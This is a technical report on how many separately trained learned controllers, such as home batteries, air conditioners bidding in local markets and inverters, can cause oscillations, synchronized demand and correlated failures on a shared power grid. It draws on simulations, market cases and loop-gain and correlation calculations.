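# Instability from many separately trained controllers on one power grid

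## How separate controllers affect one another through the grid

Every device on an electricity grid shares the same alternating current. Until recently, most of the equipment that adjusted its power automatically was large generators, which followed rules written by engineers. Buildings, batteries, solar panels and flexible loads such as water heaters now adjust their power too. Some of them use *learned controllers*, which are rules that software fitted to data or found by trial and error in a simulator. Most learned controllers are *independently trained*, meaning the developer trains and tests each one with no other controllers present or treats the others as part of a fixed environment.

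Controllers change the environment they operate in. A controller that changes the power of one battery also very slightly changes the grid's frequency, the voltage on the street and the wholesale price of electricity. Other controllers measure those same quantities and respond to them. The effect of one device is negligible, but the effect of ten thousand or ten million depends on how their responses add up, which a test of a single device cannot show.

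### Frequency

Alternating current completes 50 or 60 cycles a second, depending on the region. This grid frequency rises when generation exceeds demand and falls when demand exceeds generation, because the generators in conventional power stations spin in step with the current. When consumers draw more power than the turbines supply, the difference comes from the energy stored in the spinning generators, known as the grid's *inertia*, and the generators slow down.

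The usual description is the aggregated swing equation, which Hartmann, De Din and colleagues (2025), in *Cyber-Physical Systems on the Megawatt Scale*, use to relate small frequency swings to the power behind them:

(2E / f₀) × df/dt = ΔP − D × (f − f₀)

Here E is the energy stored in all the rotating machines, f the frequency, f₀ its nominal value, ΔP generation minus demand, and D a damping constant. The equation is essentially an energy balance. The factor of 2 appears because stored energy grows with the square of speed, so a one per cent change in frequency changes the stored energy by about two per cent. *Understanding the complexity of frequency and phase angle fluctuations in power grids* (2026) explains that one equation can describe a whole grid because all generators turn at the same speed in regular operation and their separate equations add up to one. After a large disturbance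 this is only approximately true, since distant regions can swing against each other for a while.

If a 50 Hz grid whose spinning machines store 200 gigawatt-seconds of kinetic energy suddenly loses a gigawatt of generation, its frequency starts to fall at 50 × 1 / (2 × 200) = 0.125 Hz per second, ignoring damping. At that rate, it would reach 49 Hz in eight seconds if nothing else responded, or in four seconds with half the inertia. Solar panels and batteries have no spinning mass in step with the current, so replacing conventional power stations with them reduces the grid's inertia and makes its frequency change faster after the same imbalance.

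Automatic reserves normally stop the fall in frequency. *Multi-time-scale Control of Power Systems* (Dall'Anese, Simpson-Porco and colleagues, 2026) describes how they do this in stages. Inertia responds at once. Primary control arrests the fall over the following seconds but leaves the frequency somewhat off its nominal value, and secondary control brings it back over tens of seconds to minutes. Slower economic dispatch then reschedules the power stations. Each layer can operate as if the faster one beneath it has already settled. The paper calls this separation of time scales the foundation of bulk power system operation, but fast, programmable devices make it harder to maintain.

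Many grids also have a *deadband*, a range around the nominal frequency in which reserves do nothing. *High-fidelity inference of power grid frequency distributions* (2026) fits a model to measurements from London and Stellenbosch. The model has no control inside the deadband and two regions outside it where control pushes the frequency back, at least as strongly in the farther region as in the nearer one. Small devices acting together can therefore move the frequency within the deadband without any reserve opposing them.

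### Voltage

Frequency is practically the same everywhere on a grid, while voltage is local. Power that flows through a cable changes the voltage along it, by approximately

ΔV ≈ (R × P + X × Q) / V

where P is the power that the customer exports, Q the reactive power (current that shuttles energy back and forth without delivering any on balance), and R and X the resistance and reactance of the cable. A house that exports 5 kW of solar power at 230 volts through 0.4 ohms of resistance raises its own voltage by nearly 9 volts. Neighbours on the same cable see part of that rise.

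An *inverter*, the electronics that connect solar panels or batteries to the alternating-current grid, sets P and Q. Many inverters measure the voltage at their terminals and adjust reactive power to correct it, which creates a feedback loop because each adjustment changes the voltage being measured. When several inverters share a cable, each also responds to voltage changes caused by the others. These interactions are stronger where the grid is *weak*, meaning that a given change in power causes a large change in voltage. In conference slides, the grid-monitoring company Reactive Technologies (2026) links one oscillation in a weak grid to the performance of an inverter's controller. It proposes strengthening the grid at that point, retuning the controllers, or both.

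### Price

The third shared quantity is the price of electricity. Wholesale markets generally call on the cheapest power stations first, so higher demand brings in more expensive ones and raises the price. Under *real-time pricing*, a customer pays a retail rate that follows the wholesale price hourly or more often, so shifting a battery's or thermostat's consumption to cheap periods can save the customer money.

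One household can reasonably treat the price as *exogenous*, meaning unaffected by anything the household does. Training a controller on last year's prices builds in this assumption. But if a hundred thousand households move their consumption into the same cheap hour, their combined demand raises the price, which is now *endogenous*. If devices respond to a price that reflects demand in an earlier interval, they can overshoot, push the next price too far the other way, and then respond to that.

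The market also affects the physical grid directly. In Europe, traders buy and sell electricity in blocks of 15 and 60 minutes, and scheduled generation jumps at the boundaries between them. Hartmann and colleagues found clear peaks at both periods in recordings of European grid frequency.

### What a learned controller is

Buildings ordinarily use a thermostat or a PID loop to control temperature. A PID loop sets a valve based on the current temperature error, the accumulated past error and how fast the error is changing. An engineer chooses how much weight to give each of these three terms, and the weights then stay fixed.

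In *reinforcement learning*, software tries actions, receives a numerical reward and adjusts its rule for choosing actions, called a policy, to increase the reward. *From Data to Valves* (Ali, Rehman and colleagues, 2026) describes a hotel cooling system that works this way. Every five minutes, the policy proposes a position between 0 and 100 per cent for each chilled-water valve. The reward falls when the temperature strays from its target, when energy use exceeds a threshold, when the valve moves sharply and when it is wide open. No part of the reward depends on the state of the grid or on any other building. Fixed safety rules limit each valve to a change of ten percentage points per step. These rules protect the equipment and the guests, but they do not limit the combined effect of many valves.

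*Imitation learning* trains a controller to reproduce the decisions of an expert, often a slow optimisation program, instead of using a reward. *Learning Control Policies from Heterogeneous Multi-Horizon Time Series* (2026) applies it to batteries. In one comparison, the learned controller matched the expert's decisions much more closely when the expert's objective set the battery price at 400 per kilowatt-hour than when it set the price at zero. Controllers that copy the same expert will presumably share its tendencies.

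In *predictive control*, the controller uses a model to plan several hours ahead, carries out only the first step, then takes new measurements and plans again. It counts as learned here when the model or the forecast comes from data, even though a conventional optimiser makes the final choice. Much of what companies sell as AI control of batteries seems to be of this kind.

A building's effect on the grid also depends on which part of its control system is learned. *From PID to Reinforcement Learning in Building HVAC Control* (Haghighat Damavandi, Papurello and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes reinforcement learning that tunes an existing PID loop, replaces it, works alongside predictive control, or sets the targets and schedules that ordinary loops then follow. Learned targets and schedules probably matter most for the grid, since a changed schedule can shift a whole building's consumption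 by hours.

### Where learned controllers run today

The research literature suggests that few such controllers are in use. Khabbazi, Pergantis and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons learned from field demonstrations of model predictive control and reinforcement learning*, searched 2,892 papers on these methods for heating and cooling and found that only 4 per cent were about field demonstrations. They reviewed 104 such papers, 80 on commercial buildings and 24 on homes, and concluded that industry had widely adopted neither method. They also judged that 71 per cent of the demonstrations used protocols that could give unreliable estimates of performance. More recent trials are still small. The one in *Comparative Field Deployment of Reinforcement Learning and Model Predictive Control* (2025) lasted a month in one occupied house. Ali and colleagues have connected their reinforcement-learning controller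 to 104 cooling units, but only in "shadow" mode, in which the system logs the controller's advice and never carries it out.

Companies report much larger numbers. According to Sustainable Business News, BrainBox AI, a Montreal firm that the equipment maker Trane Technologies bought in January 2025, provides services in more than 14,000 buildings. They total over 100 million square feet, an average of about 7,000 each, which is the size of a shop. According to Amazon's *Trane Technologies and AWS collaborate to accelerate energy efficiency and building decarbonization* (2025), the same software controls heating and cooling autonomously at three pilot grocery warehouses, where it cut energy use by nearly 15 per cent, and the companies plan to extend it to more than 30 sites. These figures are compatible with the smaller ones, because the 14,000 buildings may not all be under autonomous learned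 control, and commercial installations seldom produce academic papers. Still, an estimate of deployment based on journals alone would probably be too low.

Large batteries are further along, at least in using learned forecasts. Sustainability Matters' *SA utility-scale battery begins trading with OptiGrid* describes a 20 MWh battery in South Australia that bids commercially in the national market using AI forecasts and an optimiser. The Energyst's *GridBeyond launches commercial optimisation of 29.7MW battery portfolio* covers three batteries in Texas that now trade commercially in a similar way. Eurelectric's *ESB battery dispatch optimisation for grid flexibility* describes a system at the Irish utility ESB that uses machine-learning forecasts to make recommendations to human traders. For fleets of home batteries, the reinforcement-learning controller in *Adaptive Reliability Reserves for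 Residential Battery Fleets* (2026) has so far been tested only on simulated households.

Learned control is least advanced in inverters. *Model-Free DRL Control for Power Inverters* (2026) reports a reinforcement-learning controller running on a real three-phase inverter, but only on a laboratory bench, between a programmable power supply and an electronic load. The researchers had to compress the trained network into a smaller one so that it could keep up with the hardware. Grid operators could use learned controllers to reroute power flows across the grid. Malik (2026), in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation*, attributes their limited deployment to strict safety requirements, brittleness under rare disturbances and poor performance on unfamiliar grid layouts.

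### Oscillation, synchronized response and correlated failure

Many controllers on one grid can cause trouble in three distinct ways, which call for different evidence and different remedies.

An *oscillation* is a repeated swing in frequency, voltage, power or price. It may die out, persist or grow. The oscillations relevant here come from feedback loops, in which devices respond to a quantity and, by responding, change it.

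A *synchronized response* occurs when many devices change their power in the same direction at the same time. A shared clock or a published price is enough to cause one without a feedback loop, even if every device is working as its designer intended.

In a *correlated failure*, many devices fail or err at once from a common cause, such as a shared setting, model or data source. The hotel system of Ali and colleagues uses the same trained weights for every unit of every type. This is efficient, but a flaw in those weights would be present in all 104 units.

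*Functional role of synchronization* (Mehta and Meyn, 2025) gives the example of domestic water heaters. Each heater switches on when its tank cools to a lower limit and off when it reaches an upper one. A large population draws fairly steady power because the heaters cycle at different times. If a grid operator sends them all a signal that isn't carefully designed, they can synchronize and cause massive surges in demand. In the Kuramoto model, the standard mathematical account of such populations, oscillators run independently until the coupling between them reaches a critical strength, at which point they abruptly synchronize. This critical strength is higher when their natural rhythms vary more.

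### How small correlations add up

Suppose that N devices each vary their power around an average with standard deviation s, and that any two of them have correlation r. The variance of the total is the sum of the N separate variances plus a contribution from each of the N(N − 1) ordered pairs, so the total has standard deviation

s × √(N + N(N − 1)r)

For 10,000 devices with s = 1 kW the results are these:

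| Correlation r | Standard deviation of the total |
|---|---|
| 0 | 100 kW |
| 0.01 | about 1,000 kW |
| 0.1 | about 3,160 kW |
| 1 | 10,000 kW |

Independent devices largely cancel one another out, which is why utilities have never needed to build for every kettle at once. Even a slight correlation between devices can undo this. At r = 0.01, the combined swing is already ten times larger than it would be if the devices were independent, yet nobody watching two of them would notice. The uncertainty in a measured correlation is roughly 1/√n for n independent readings, so telling 0.01 from zero with any confidence takes about 40,000 readings, or more than four months at one reading every five minutes.

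The gap also widens as the number of devices, N, increases, because the swing grows with the square root of N without correlation and almost in proportion to N with it. The combined swing of ten million such devices would have a standard deviation of about 3.2 megawatts at r = 0 and about 3.2 gigawatts at r = 0.1. If a 3.2-gigawatt swing happened all at once on the 200 gigawatt-second grid described earlier, the frequency would start to change at about 0.4 Hz per second.

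The formula applies whether or not a controller is learned, and learning could raise or lower r. A shared policy or forecast should raise it. But Ju and Crozier, in *Learning a Local Trading Strategy*, found that for grid-scale batteries sited with solar farms, reinforcement learning produced more varied charging and discharging across locations than simple rules did. They suggest that this could reduce the problem of many similar actions adding up.

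### How small gains add up

The correlation example has no feedback. In a feedback loop, the key quantity is the *loop gain*, the factor by which a disturbance is multiplied on each pass around the loop. Suppose that devices respond to a price, that the price reflects demand in the previous interval, and that each device adds 0.0001 to the loop gain. When demand is 1 MW too high, the next price is high, and the devices together cut back by the loop gain times 1 MW. Demand is then too low, so the following price is low and the devices raise their demand too far.

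With 8,000 devices the gain is 0.8, so an initial error of 1 MW becomes −0.8 MW, then 0.64 MW, and shrinks to about 0.11 MW after ten passes. With 12,000 of the same devices the gain is 1.2, and the error grows to about 6.2 MW after ten passes. A single device tested alone has a gain of only 0.0001 and passes easily. A trial of a hundred devices, with a gain of 0.01, would also pass. In practice the error eventually stops growing because a device cannot exceed its rated power, but the power then keeps swinging or equipment disconnects to protect itself.

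A loop can cause problems before its gain reaches 1. Under continual small random disturbances, a loop with gain g increases their standard deviation by a factor of 1/√(1 − g²), which is 1.7 at a gain of 0.8 and 3.2 at 0.95. An operator might see a fleet's fluctuations grow year by year without a clear threshold.

The delay causes the problem, rather than the size of the response. If the same 12,000 devices could respond instantly, they would cut the original disturbance to 1/(1 + 1.2), or about 45 per cent of its size. The calculation for delayed responses assumes that all the devices have the same delay; if their delays differ, the responses partly cancel. Delay also causes trouble in existing equipment. *Synchrophasor data-driven investigation of real-world unstable controller dynamics* (Mishra, Pudasaini and colleagues, 2026), by a team mostly from the American utility Dominion Energy,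 lists control delays among the root causes of unstable behaviour, alongside hardware design and nonlinear logic.

### Recorded disturbances

An early December 2026 search of web and news reports found no grid disturbance attributed to learned controllers. The recorded cases with an established cause involve conventional controllers. On 19 April 2025, a fire tripped a lightly loaded power line between Georgia and Russia. According to *Analysis of the large disturbance in Georgian power system* (2026), swings at about 0.5 Hz then grew until the system collapsed, cutting off more than 90 per cent of Georgia's consumers. The main cause was incorrect frequency and voltage control at large hydroelectric plants.

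Artificial intelligence appears in recent grid warnings as a load rather than a controller. *NERC's level 3 alert puts data centres on notice* (Bonner, 2026) covers an urgent alert from the North American reliability regulator about power fluctuations at AI data centres. Those fluctuations would be a concern whatever kind of controller ran the data centres.

The absence of a known case is only weak reassurance, because few learned controllers act on the grid directly, and investigators who trace a problem to an inverter have little reason to ask whether an engineer or a training algorithm set its parameters. Some events also remain unexplained. A large amount of power disconnected from PJM, the largest grid in the United States, on 22 July 2026, and *Massive disconnect of power roiled largest US electric grid* (McLaughlin, 2026) reported the same day that the cause was unknown. *Mysterious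 voltage oscillations* (Parkinson, 2026) describes voltage swings in Australia that may delay plans to run the grid there without conventional generators. The suspected cause is rooftop and other small-scale solar.

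## Air conditioners that bid in an electricity market

Under real-time pricing, each household decides how to respond to the price. *Transactive control* moves that decision into a small local market. Every few minutes, each air conditioner's thermostat submits a bid for power, and a coordinator sends back a price. Demonstration projects have used such markets to reduce demand and congestion at peak times. However, *Load Synchronization and Sustained Oscillations Induced by Transactive Control* (Nazir and Hiskens, 2017) describes a simulated market in which the air conditioners synchronized and their combined demand swung up and down. These air conditioners follow a simple rule written by engineers, not a learned one, which makes the causes of the swings easier to trace.

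### How temperature becomes a bid

An air conditioner bids a mid-range price when the room is at the temperature the resident chose. The bid rises in a straight line as the room warms, until it reaches a cap. It falls as the room cools, and is zero below a lower limit. The slope can differ between households. Each bid also states the average power the unit would draw if it ran for the next five minutes.

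The coordinator starts with a base price and adds up the power requested in all bids at or above it. If the total is within the limit of the feeder, the line that supplies the neighbourhood, the base price stands. Otherwise the coordinator raises the price until the remaining bids fit. Suppose the feeder can supply two air conditioners, the base price is $15 per megawatt-hour, and three identical air conditioners bid $40, $30 and $20. The price rises above $20 and the third one waits. The other two may run, but each still cycles on and off under its own thermostat.

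The simulation contained 1,000 air conditioners with a combined maximum power of 5.6 MW. The feeder limit was 70 per cent of that, or about 3.9 MW. Bids ranged from $10 to $50, and the market cleared every five minutes.

### How a price change aligns the devices

In the main experiment, the base price was $42 for six hours, $20 for the next six, and $9 after that. The rooms started at different temperatures. At $42 most bids were too low, so most units stayed off and the rooms warmed. By about minute 200 their temperatures had converged.

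When the price dropped to $20, most units bid enough to run. Demand reached the feeder limit, the clearing price rose above the base price, and the market rationed the power. From minute 480 to minute 720, demand stayed flat, with no visible sign of a problem on the feeder, and the rooms stayed close to their chosen temperatures.

The drop to $9 put the price below the normal range of bids, so the market no longer kept units from running. Each one cooled its room to the lower thermostat limit, switched off, and started again once the room had warmed. Because the rooms were at similar points in this cycle, the units switched together. Demand repeatedly reached the 3.9 MW limit, which cut off the peaks. The paper plots these swings but does not give their size in numbers.

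The base price was constant throughout these swings. The hours at $42 had aligned the room temperatures, which were still aligned when the price stopped restraining the units. In practice, a sudden price change could come from a factory starting up, many electric cars charging, or someone tampering with the signal.

### Similar bids, feeder limits and lockouts

Large price steps are only one cause of sharp fluctuations in demand. In another run, demand still fluctuated sharply while the base price moved between $20 and $30. The rooms had warmed to around 20.6 °C, where many bids were close to the price, so a small drop in the price switched many units on and a small rise switched them off again. The slopes of the bid curves differed only slightly in this run.

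Giving residents different temperature settings didn't stop the units from synchronizing. A bid depends on how far a room is from its own setting, so a room set to 20 °C and one set to 22 °C can submit the same bid when each is half a degree too warm. When units fell into groups with similar bid curves, each group synchronized separately, and total demand became an irregular mixture of several rhythms.

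The feeder limit also caused oscillations. Nazir and Hiskens alternated the base price between $14 and $24. The rooms warmed while the price was high, so each time it fell, nearly all the units bid enough to run, but the limit admitted only the highest bidders. As those units cooled their rooms, their bids fell and another group took over. The limit protected the feeder, but it also split the units into groups that switched on in turn. A higher limit would be reached less often.

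A second paper, *A Dynamical Systems Approach to Modeling and Analysis of Transactive Energy Coordination* (Nazir and Hiskens, 2018), examines lockouts, which keep a fully cooled unit off until its room has warmed by a set amount. Without a lockout, a unit whose bid hovers around the clearing price can switch on and off every few minutes. However, lockouts make the on and off periods longer, and units that enter lockout together also leave it together. A constant price of $30 stopped the units before they reached lockout, and total demand settled. At a constant $10, units cooled their rooms to 19 °C, entered lockout and became available again only above 19.6 °C, so demand oscillated. The swings were larger when the rooms started within 0.4 °C of one another than when they started within 2 °C.

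### When swings grow

For identical devices, Nazir and Hiskens derive a simple rule. Let u be the average share of units that are running. From one market interval to the next,

u(next) = α × u(now) + constant, where α = a − γ × β × K

Here a is the fraction of its stored cooling that a room keeps over one interval, γ is the cooling that a running unit adds, β is the slope of the bid curve, and K is how strongly a higher bid increases the chance of running. The number α works like the loop gain described earlier, except that it can be positive or negative. Demand settles smoothly when α is between 0 and 1, swings with shrinking amplitude when α is between −1 and 0, and swings with growing amplitude when α is below −1.

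They work through two cases. With a = 0.9, γ = 0.1, β = 50 and K = 0.02, α is 0.8 and demand settles with half the units running. With a = 0.7, γ = 0.25, β = 150 and K = 0.05, α is −1.175 and the swings grow. They conclude that poorly insulated houses with large air conditioners and aggressive bids can make the system unstable.

The conclusion is reasonable, but the second case illustrates it poorly because its equilibrium has the units running 103 per cent of the time. Real units would stay on, and demand would be constant. If γ were 0.35, as with a more powerful air conditioner, the units would run 77 per cent of the time at equilibrium, and α would be about −1.9. Demand would then swing, up to the level at which every unit was on.

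The rule also leaves out lockouts, feeder limits and the fact that a single unit is either on or off. These features caused much of the trouble in the simulations.

### Keeping the population spread out

To include them, Nazir and Hiskens built a model that follows the population instead of each device. It sorts the units into bins by bid price and by state: cleared to run, waiting for a lower price, or in lockout. Twenty price ranges and three states make 60 bins. A matrix A, estimated from simulated air conditioners, gives the probability that a unit in one bin will be in any other bin ten minutes later. If X is the list of shares in all the bins, then

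X(next) = A × X(now)

The eigenvalues of A describe how patterns in the population grow or fade, and so show whether demand will oscillate. They were real at $30, where demand settled, and included complex pairs at $10, where it oscillated. The model was inaccurate with only ten price ranges, but with 20 or more it followed the simulated demand reasonably well for several hours. It understates how long the oscillation at $10 lasts, because the oscillation dies out in the model but would continue indefinitely in an idealized population of identical units.

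The researchers then used the bins in a predictive controller, which plans which units should run over the next two or three hours and sets prices to match. Synchronization appears in this model as a crowded bin. The controller can discourage it by capping the share of units in any one bin, or by applying a penalty that grows with the square of the difference between each bin's share and the average share.

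The test case was a network of 1,473 mostly residential customers in Austin, Texas, with an 8 MW feeder limit and up to 4.4 MW of air conditioning. An exact version of the controller had to switch each bin entirely on or entirely off. A relaxed version could plan to run part of a bin. These are the results for three-hour plans:

| Version | Measure against synchronization | Largest share in one bin | Average air-conditioning demand | Peak total demand | Average price per MWh | Error, as share of 8 MW |
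|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | None | 39% | 1.28 MW | 5.19 MW | $33.7 | 0.8% |
| Exact | Penalty | 16% | 2.62 MW | 8.00 MW | $40.4 | 0.7% |
| Relaxed | Penalty and 25% cap | 25% | 1.21 MW | 5.20 MW | $33.4 | 3.2% |
| Relaxed | Penalty and 15% cap | 15% | 1.28 MW | 6.78 MW | $33.7 | 7.9% |

In the exact version, spreading the units out doubled air-conditioning demand, raised the average price by a fifth, and pushed peak demand to the feeder limit. Presumably the controller had to cool some rooms more than necessary to keep their units from cycling in sync with the others.

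The relaxed version with a 25 per cent cap avoided those costs, but its predictions were worse. Its error of 3.2 per cent was about 0.26 MW, or roughly a fifth of the average air-conditioning demand. The error arose because the plan could require only half the units in a bin to run, but the price signal switched on all of them. Tightening the cap to 15 per cent made this mismatch much larger. The relaxed version was faster to solve, taking under 2 seconds compared with 95 for the exact one.

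These results are encouraging but narrow. They cover only single plans that start at 6 p.m., and Nazir and Hiskens leave repeated replanning to future work. The table also has no relaxed run without the measures against synchronization, so it can't show what is lost by adding them. Finally, the controller depends on an operator who knows how the whole population is distributed across the bins. Independently trained controllers would have no such operator unless somebody added one.

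### Earlier theory of real-time pricing

In most of these simulations, the base price was set outside the model and didn't respond to demand. Roozbehani, Dahleh and Mitter (2011), in *Volatility of Power Grids under Real-Time Pricing*, had already studied the case where demand feeds back into the price. In their basic model, the grid operator doesn't know how customers will respond, so it assumes that demand in the next interval will equal demand in the last one. It sets the price at the cost of producing one more unit at that level. Customers adjust their demand to the price, and the operator uses the new demand to set the next price.

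Whether this settles down depends on two *elasticities*, the percentage changes in demand and in supply when the price changes by one per cent. The market is stable if

|elasticity of demand| / elasticity of supply < 1

at every price. Near equilibrium, this ratio is the loop gain. Suppose that a price 1 per cent too high cuts demand by 0.2 per cent, and that supply changes by 0.5 per cent for each 1 per cent change in price. To match the lower demand, the next price must be 0.4 per cent too low, so the gain is 0.4. If batteries and smart thermostats raised the response of demand to 0.6 per cent, the gain would be 1.2.

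The condition is sufficient for stability but not always necessary. In one of the paper's examples, the ratio reached 2 at some prices, yet the paper proves that the market was stable by using a modified definition of elasticity. It also shows that, below the threshold, volatility cannot exceed a constant divided by one minus the ratio. This upper limit doubles when the ratio rises from 0.8 to 0.9.

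Customers who don't see real-time prices help stabilize the market, because their demand makes total demand less sensitive to price. Roozbehani and colleagues therefore expect little trouble while only a small part of the population pays real-time prices. In a simulated day with prices every five minutes, real-time pricing made one market, in which nearly all demand responded to price, 51 times as volatile. It made another, with much more fixed demand and a different cost curve, 2.3 times as volatile. Better forecasting by the operator gave only limited help. In their simulations, forecasts based on a weighted sum of past demand could not stabilize the market from every starting point once the ratio exceeded about 1.05.

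The theory assumes smooth cost curves, negligible losses, no congested lines, no limits on generating capacity, and reserves that are always available at the same cost as ordinary generation. It also assumes that customers and producers take the price as given. For air conditioners, the most important simplification is that demand depends only on the current price. In practice, demand also depends on the room's temperature, which earlier prices have affected. A population of air conditioners could therefore satisfy the elasticity condition and still swing, as Nazir and Hiskens' units did at a constant price of $9.

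### Overreaction to Dutch imbalance prices

Overreaction to a price signal has been measured in the Netherlands, where the devices belong to energy companies instead of households. European grid operators hold these companies financially responsible for keeping to their schedules. A company pays if it deviates in a direction that worsens the grid's imbalance, and can earn money if it deviates in a direction that helps. *Balancing markets*, a page by the Dutch grid operator TenneT, calls deliberate helpful deviations passive balancing. To guide them, TenneT publishes a table, described in its *Balance delta*, that shows minute by minute which reserves it has called on and their prices.

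*Insights from Game Theory into the Impact of Smart Balancing* (Lips and Lens, 2025) describes a November 2024 notice in which TenneT reported that its use of reserves was oscillating persistently, with amplitudes of up to 1 GW, because companies were reacting to the data very quickly and in very large volumes. TenneT warned that the oscillations "pose a risk to the system stability of the entire continent". The data were two minutes old when companies received them, so this was a delayed feedback loop like the one in the loop-gain example. Lips and Lens describe the companies' control methods as unknown. Some companies may have used learned controllers, but the paper doesn't establish that any did.

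TenneT responded by temporarily lengthening the delay to five minutes, increasing its reserves, redesigning its own controller and limiting how fast participating equipment could change its power. It intended the longer delay to make companies less certain that reacting would be profitable.

Lips and Lens think the delay could backfire. They modelled two companies, each with 150 MW of flexible power, after the loss of a 200 MW power station. A company that responds alone helps and makes a profit, but if both respond, they overshoot and both lose money. The companies play this game repeatedly and adjust their strategies according to the results, in a standard model of learning. When they always chose the option that had worked best, they almost never overshot. When they kept some randomness in their choices, they overshot in 14 to 26 per cent of rounds on average, depending on the scenario.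 Overshoots were more common when companies decided later in the 15-minute settlement period, which is why a longer delay might not help. Because the game has only two players and records how often they overshoot, not by how much, it can't show whether TenneT's measures worked overall. But it suggests that companies learning separately from their own profits won't necessarily learn to avoid overshooting together.

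Withholding the data would not necessarily end passive balancing either. Tolstrup, Úbeda and Hebb (2026), in *Study on passive balancing and publication of price information*, found that companies respond to imbalance prices even where the rules forbid it. They also point out that passive balancing has benefits, since it can bring in cheap equipment that cannot take part in the reserve markets.

A simulation of the Belgian market suggests where the benefits might end. *Herd Behavior in Decentralized Balancing Models* (Bruninx, Decuyper and colleagues, 2026) added batteries that charge when the latest one-minute price is below one threshold and discharge when it is above another. The researchers fitted the thresholds to 2022 prices and ran the batteries on 2023 market data. By the definition used here, these are very simple learned controllers, trained independently on prices they could not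 affect.

With 200 MW of batteries, the grid operator's balancing costs fell by about 12.5 per cent. Above that, the batteries increasingly overshot, and the operator had to use reserves to correct them. At 450 MW and above, costs were higher than with no added batteries. Three price formulas gave the same general pattern. The simulation leaves out the sharing of reserves with neighbouring countries, so the exact turning point may differ in practice.

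The 15-minute averages that determine what companies pay barely changed as batteries were added, because the swings within each period cancelled out. The batteries also remained profitable above 450 MW, so their owners would have had little financial reason to stop.

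## Home batteries that follow the same hourly price

Home batteries on real-time pricing usually follow the hourly price that the wholesale market sets the day before, a slower signal than the one the Belgian batteries followed. The equipment most at risk is the transformer that supplies a street or a small neighbourhood. If every battery it supplies charges in the cheapest hour of the night, their combined load could exceed the old evening peak. Engineers call the highest combined load of a group of customers the *coincident peak*, as opposed to the sum of their separate peaks.

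In nearly all published simulations, price-following batteries create new peaks of this kind. The economist Lion Hirth argues that most of these peaks appear only because the simulations leave out the batteries' own effect on the price.

### Batteries that wait for a low price

*Collective effects and synchronization of demand in real-time demand response* (Han, Witthaut and colleagues, 2022) models many homes that share one price. Each home has a battery and a controller that checks the price once an hour. If the price is below an acceptable level, the home draws its power from the grid and charges the battery at full power. Otherwise it runs on the battery. The acceptable level falls as the battery fills. In one example, a home with an empty battery will accept a price up to twice as high as a home with a nearly full one will.

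The researchers tried many settings against a simulated price and kept those that gave the lowest electricity cost, so these controllers, like the Belgian batteries, count as learned. Every home used the same settings. The price was a random series with the average and variability of German intraday prices from 2014 to 2020, and the homes could not affect it. For a single household with a 40 kWh battery, the method cut the cost of electricity by more than three quarters.

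The trouble appears when the loads add up. Each home uses half a kilowatt on average, with random variations that are independent of the neighbours'. For 1,000 homes without batteries, these variations give a standard deviation of only about 7 kW around a total of 500 kW. With batteries, the total load is often close to zero or close to its maximum, and a graph of how often each level occurs looks like the cross-section of a bathtub. The maximum is about

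N × (charging power + average demand)

where N is the number of homes. With 10 kWh batteries that charge at 2 kW, it comes to 2.5 kW per home, or 2.5 MW for the 1,000 homes. That is five times the average load.

In the simulations, total demand exceeded twice its average only when homes had batteries and the battery capacity passed a threshold. Increasing the capacity further made the extreme peaks rarer but higher, because the homes bought their electricity in fewer hours.

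These peaks don't always coincide with the lowest prices. After a long expensive spell, all the batteries are empty and all the controllers will charge them even at a fairly high price. When the price dips, the batteries all charge at once, possibly while generation is still scarce. If expensive spells last very long, the batteries run out and the homes have to buy power as they need it. This spreads out the load, but the households lose most of their savings.

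The fivefold figure needs some care because demand in this model has no daily pattern. Real homes already use much more than their average on a winter evening, and utilities size transformers for that. The identical settings also make synchronization more likely. The fixed price is the assumption that matters most in the later dispute.

### Eighteen simulations with fixed prices

*The overlooked price feedback* (Hirth, 2026) drew on more than 360 papers and found 18 simulations and one field experiment that measure how price-following home batteries affect a local grid. The review leaves out the model by Han and colleagues because it doesn't represent a local grid.

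Sixteen of the 18 simulations produce a new peak or a similar strain on the grid, and the other two do so in part. The increase in the peak varies widely. In a simulation of 74 homes in southwest Germany by Riedel and colleagues (2024), the combined peak rose from 105 to 263 kW, while Pimm and colleagues (2018) found an increase of only 2 per cent in Britain. A new peak doesn't always cause an overload. Lersch and colleagues (2025) found that the highest load on a transformer rose from 29 to 70 per cent of its rating. Stute and Kühnbach (2023) found that the hours of overload rose from 2 to 111 a year, although the highest load fell.

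None of the 18 lets the batteries affect the wholesale price. Hirth regards this as a shared error that makes the peaks too large. The objection is serious for the 11 that include real-time pricing. It applies less to the other seven, which simulate only time-of-use rates or network charges, because those are fixed in advance.

### Letting the price respond

To measure the error, Hirth simulated 100 German single-family homes behind one transformer, using weather, demand and prices from 2025. Half the homes have solar panels. Without batteries, their combined load peaks at 169 kW on a February evening. Up to 50 homes then get an 8 kWh battery that charges at up to 4 kW. An optimizer plans each battery's charging a month at a time to minimize the household's bill, with perfect knowledge of the prices, the household's demand and its solar output.

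The model assumes that Germany has 190,000 identical grids like this one. When half of all households in them own a battery, the national fleet holds 76 GWh and can charge at 38 GW. The wholesale price, in euros per megawatt-hour, is

p = 0.0018 × R³ + ε

where R is the *net load* in gigawatts, meaning the demand left for conventional power stations after wind, solar and storage, and ε is the part of the actual 2025 price that the curve doesn't explain.

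On this curve, the price at a net load of 20 GW is about €14, ignoring ε. If the whole fleet then charged at full power, the net load would reach 58 GW and the price about €351, roughly four times the year's average. No sensible battery owner would charge at that price, but a simulation with fixed prices ignores the increase and would still have every battery charging in that hour at €14.

Hirth therefore solved for prices and charging together, until no battery could save money by charging at a different time. The results for 50 batteries are these, with the peak measured as the average load in the highest 1 per cent of hours:

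| Result | Fixed price | Price that responds |
|---|---|---|
| Change in peak import from the grid | +83% | −6% |
| Change in peak export to the grid | +1% | −15% |
| Hours a year with all batteries at full power in the same direction | 169 | 7 |
| Average correlation between two batteries | 0.88 | 0.54 |

With few batteries, the fixed-price and responsive-price versions agree, because a small fleet barely moves the price. The batteries reduce the peak in both, since prices tend to be low when local demand is low. As ownership grows, a new import peak appears at 15 to 20 per cent of households if the price is fixed, but never appears on this measure if the price responds. The highest hourly peak of the year still rises in both versions, by 65 per cent with a fixed price and 3 per cent with a responsive one.

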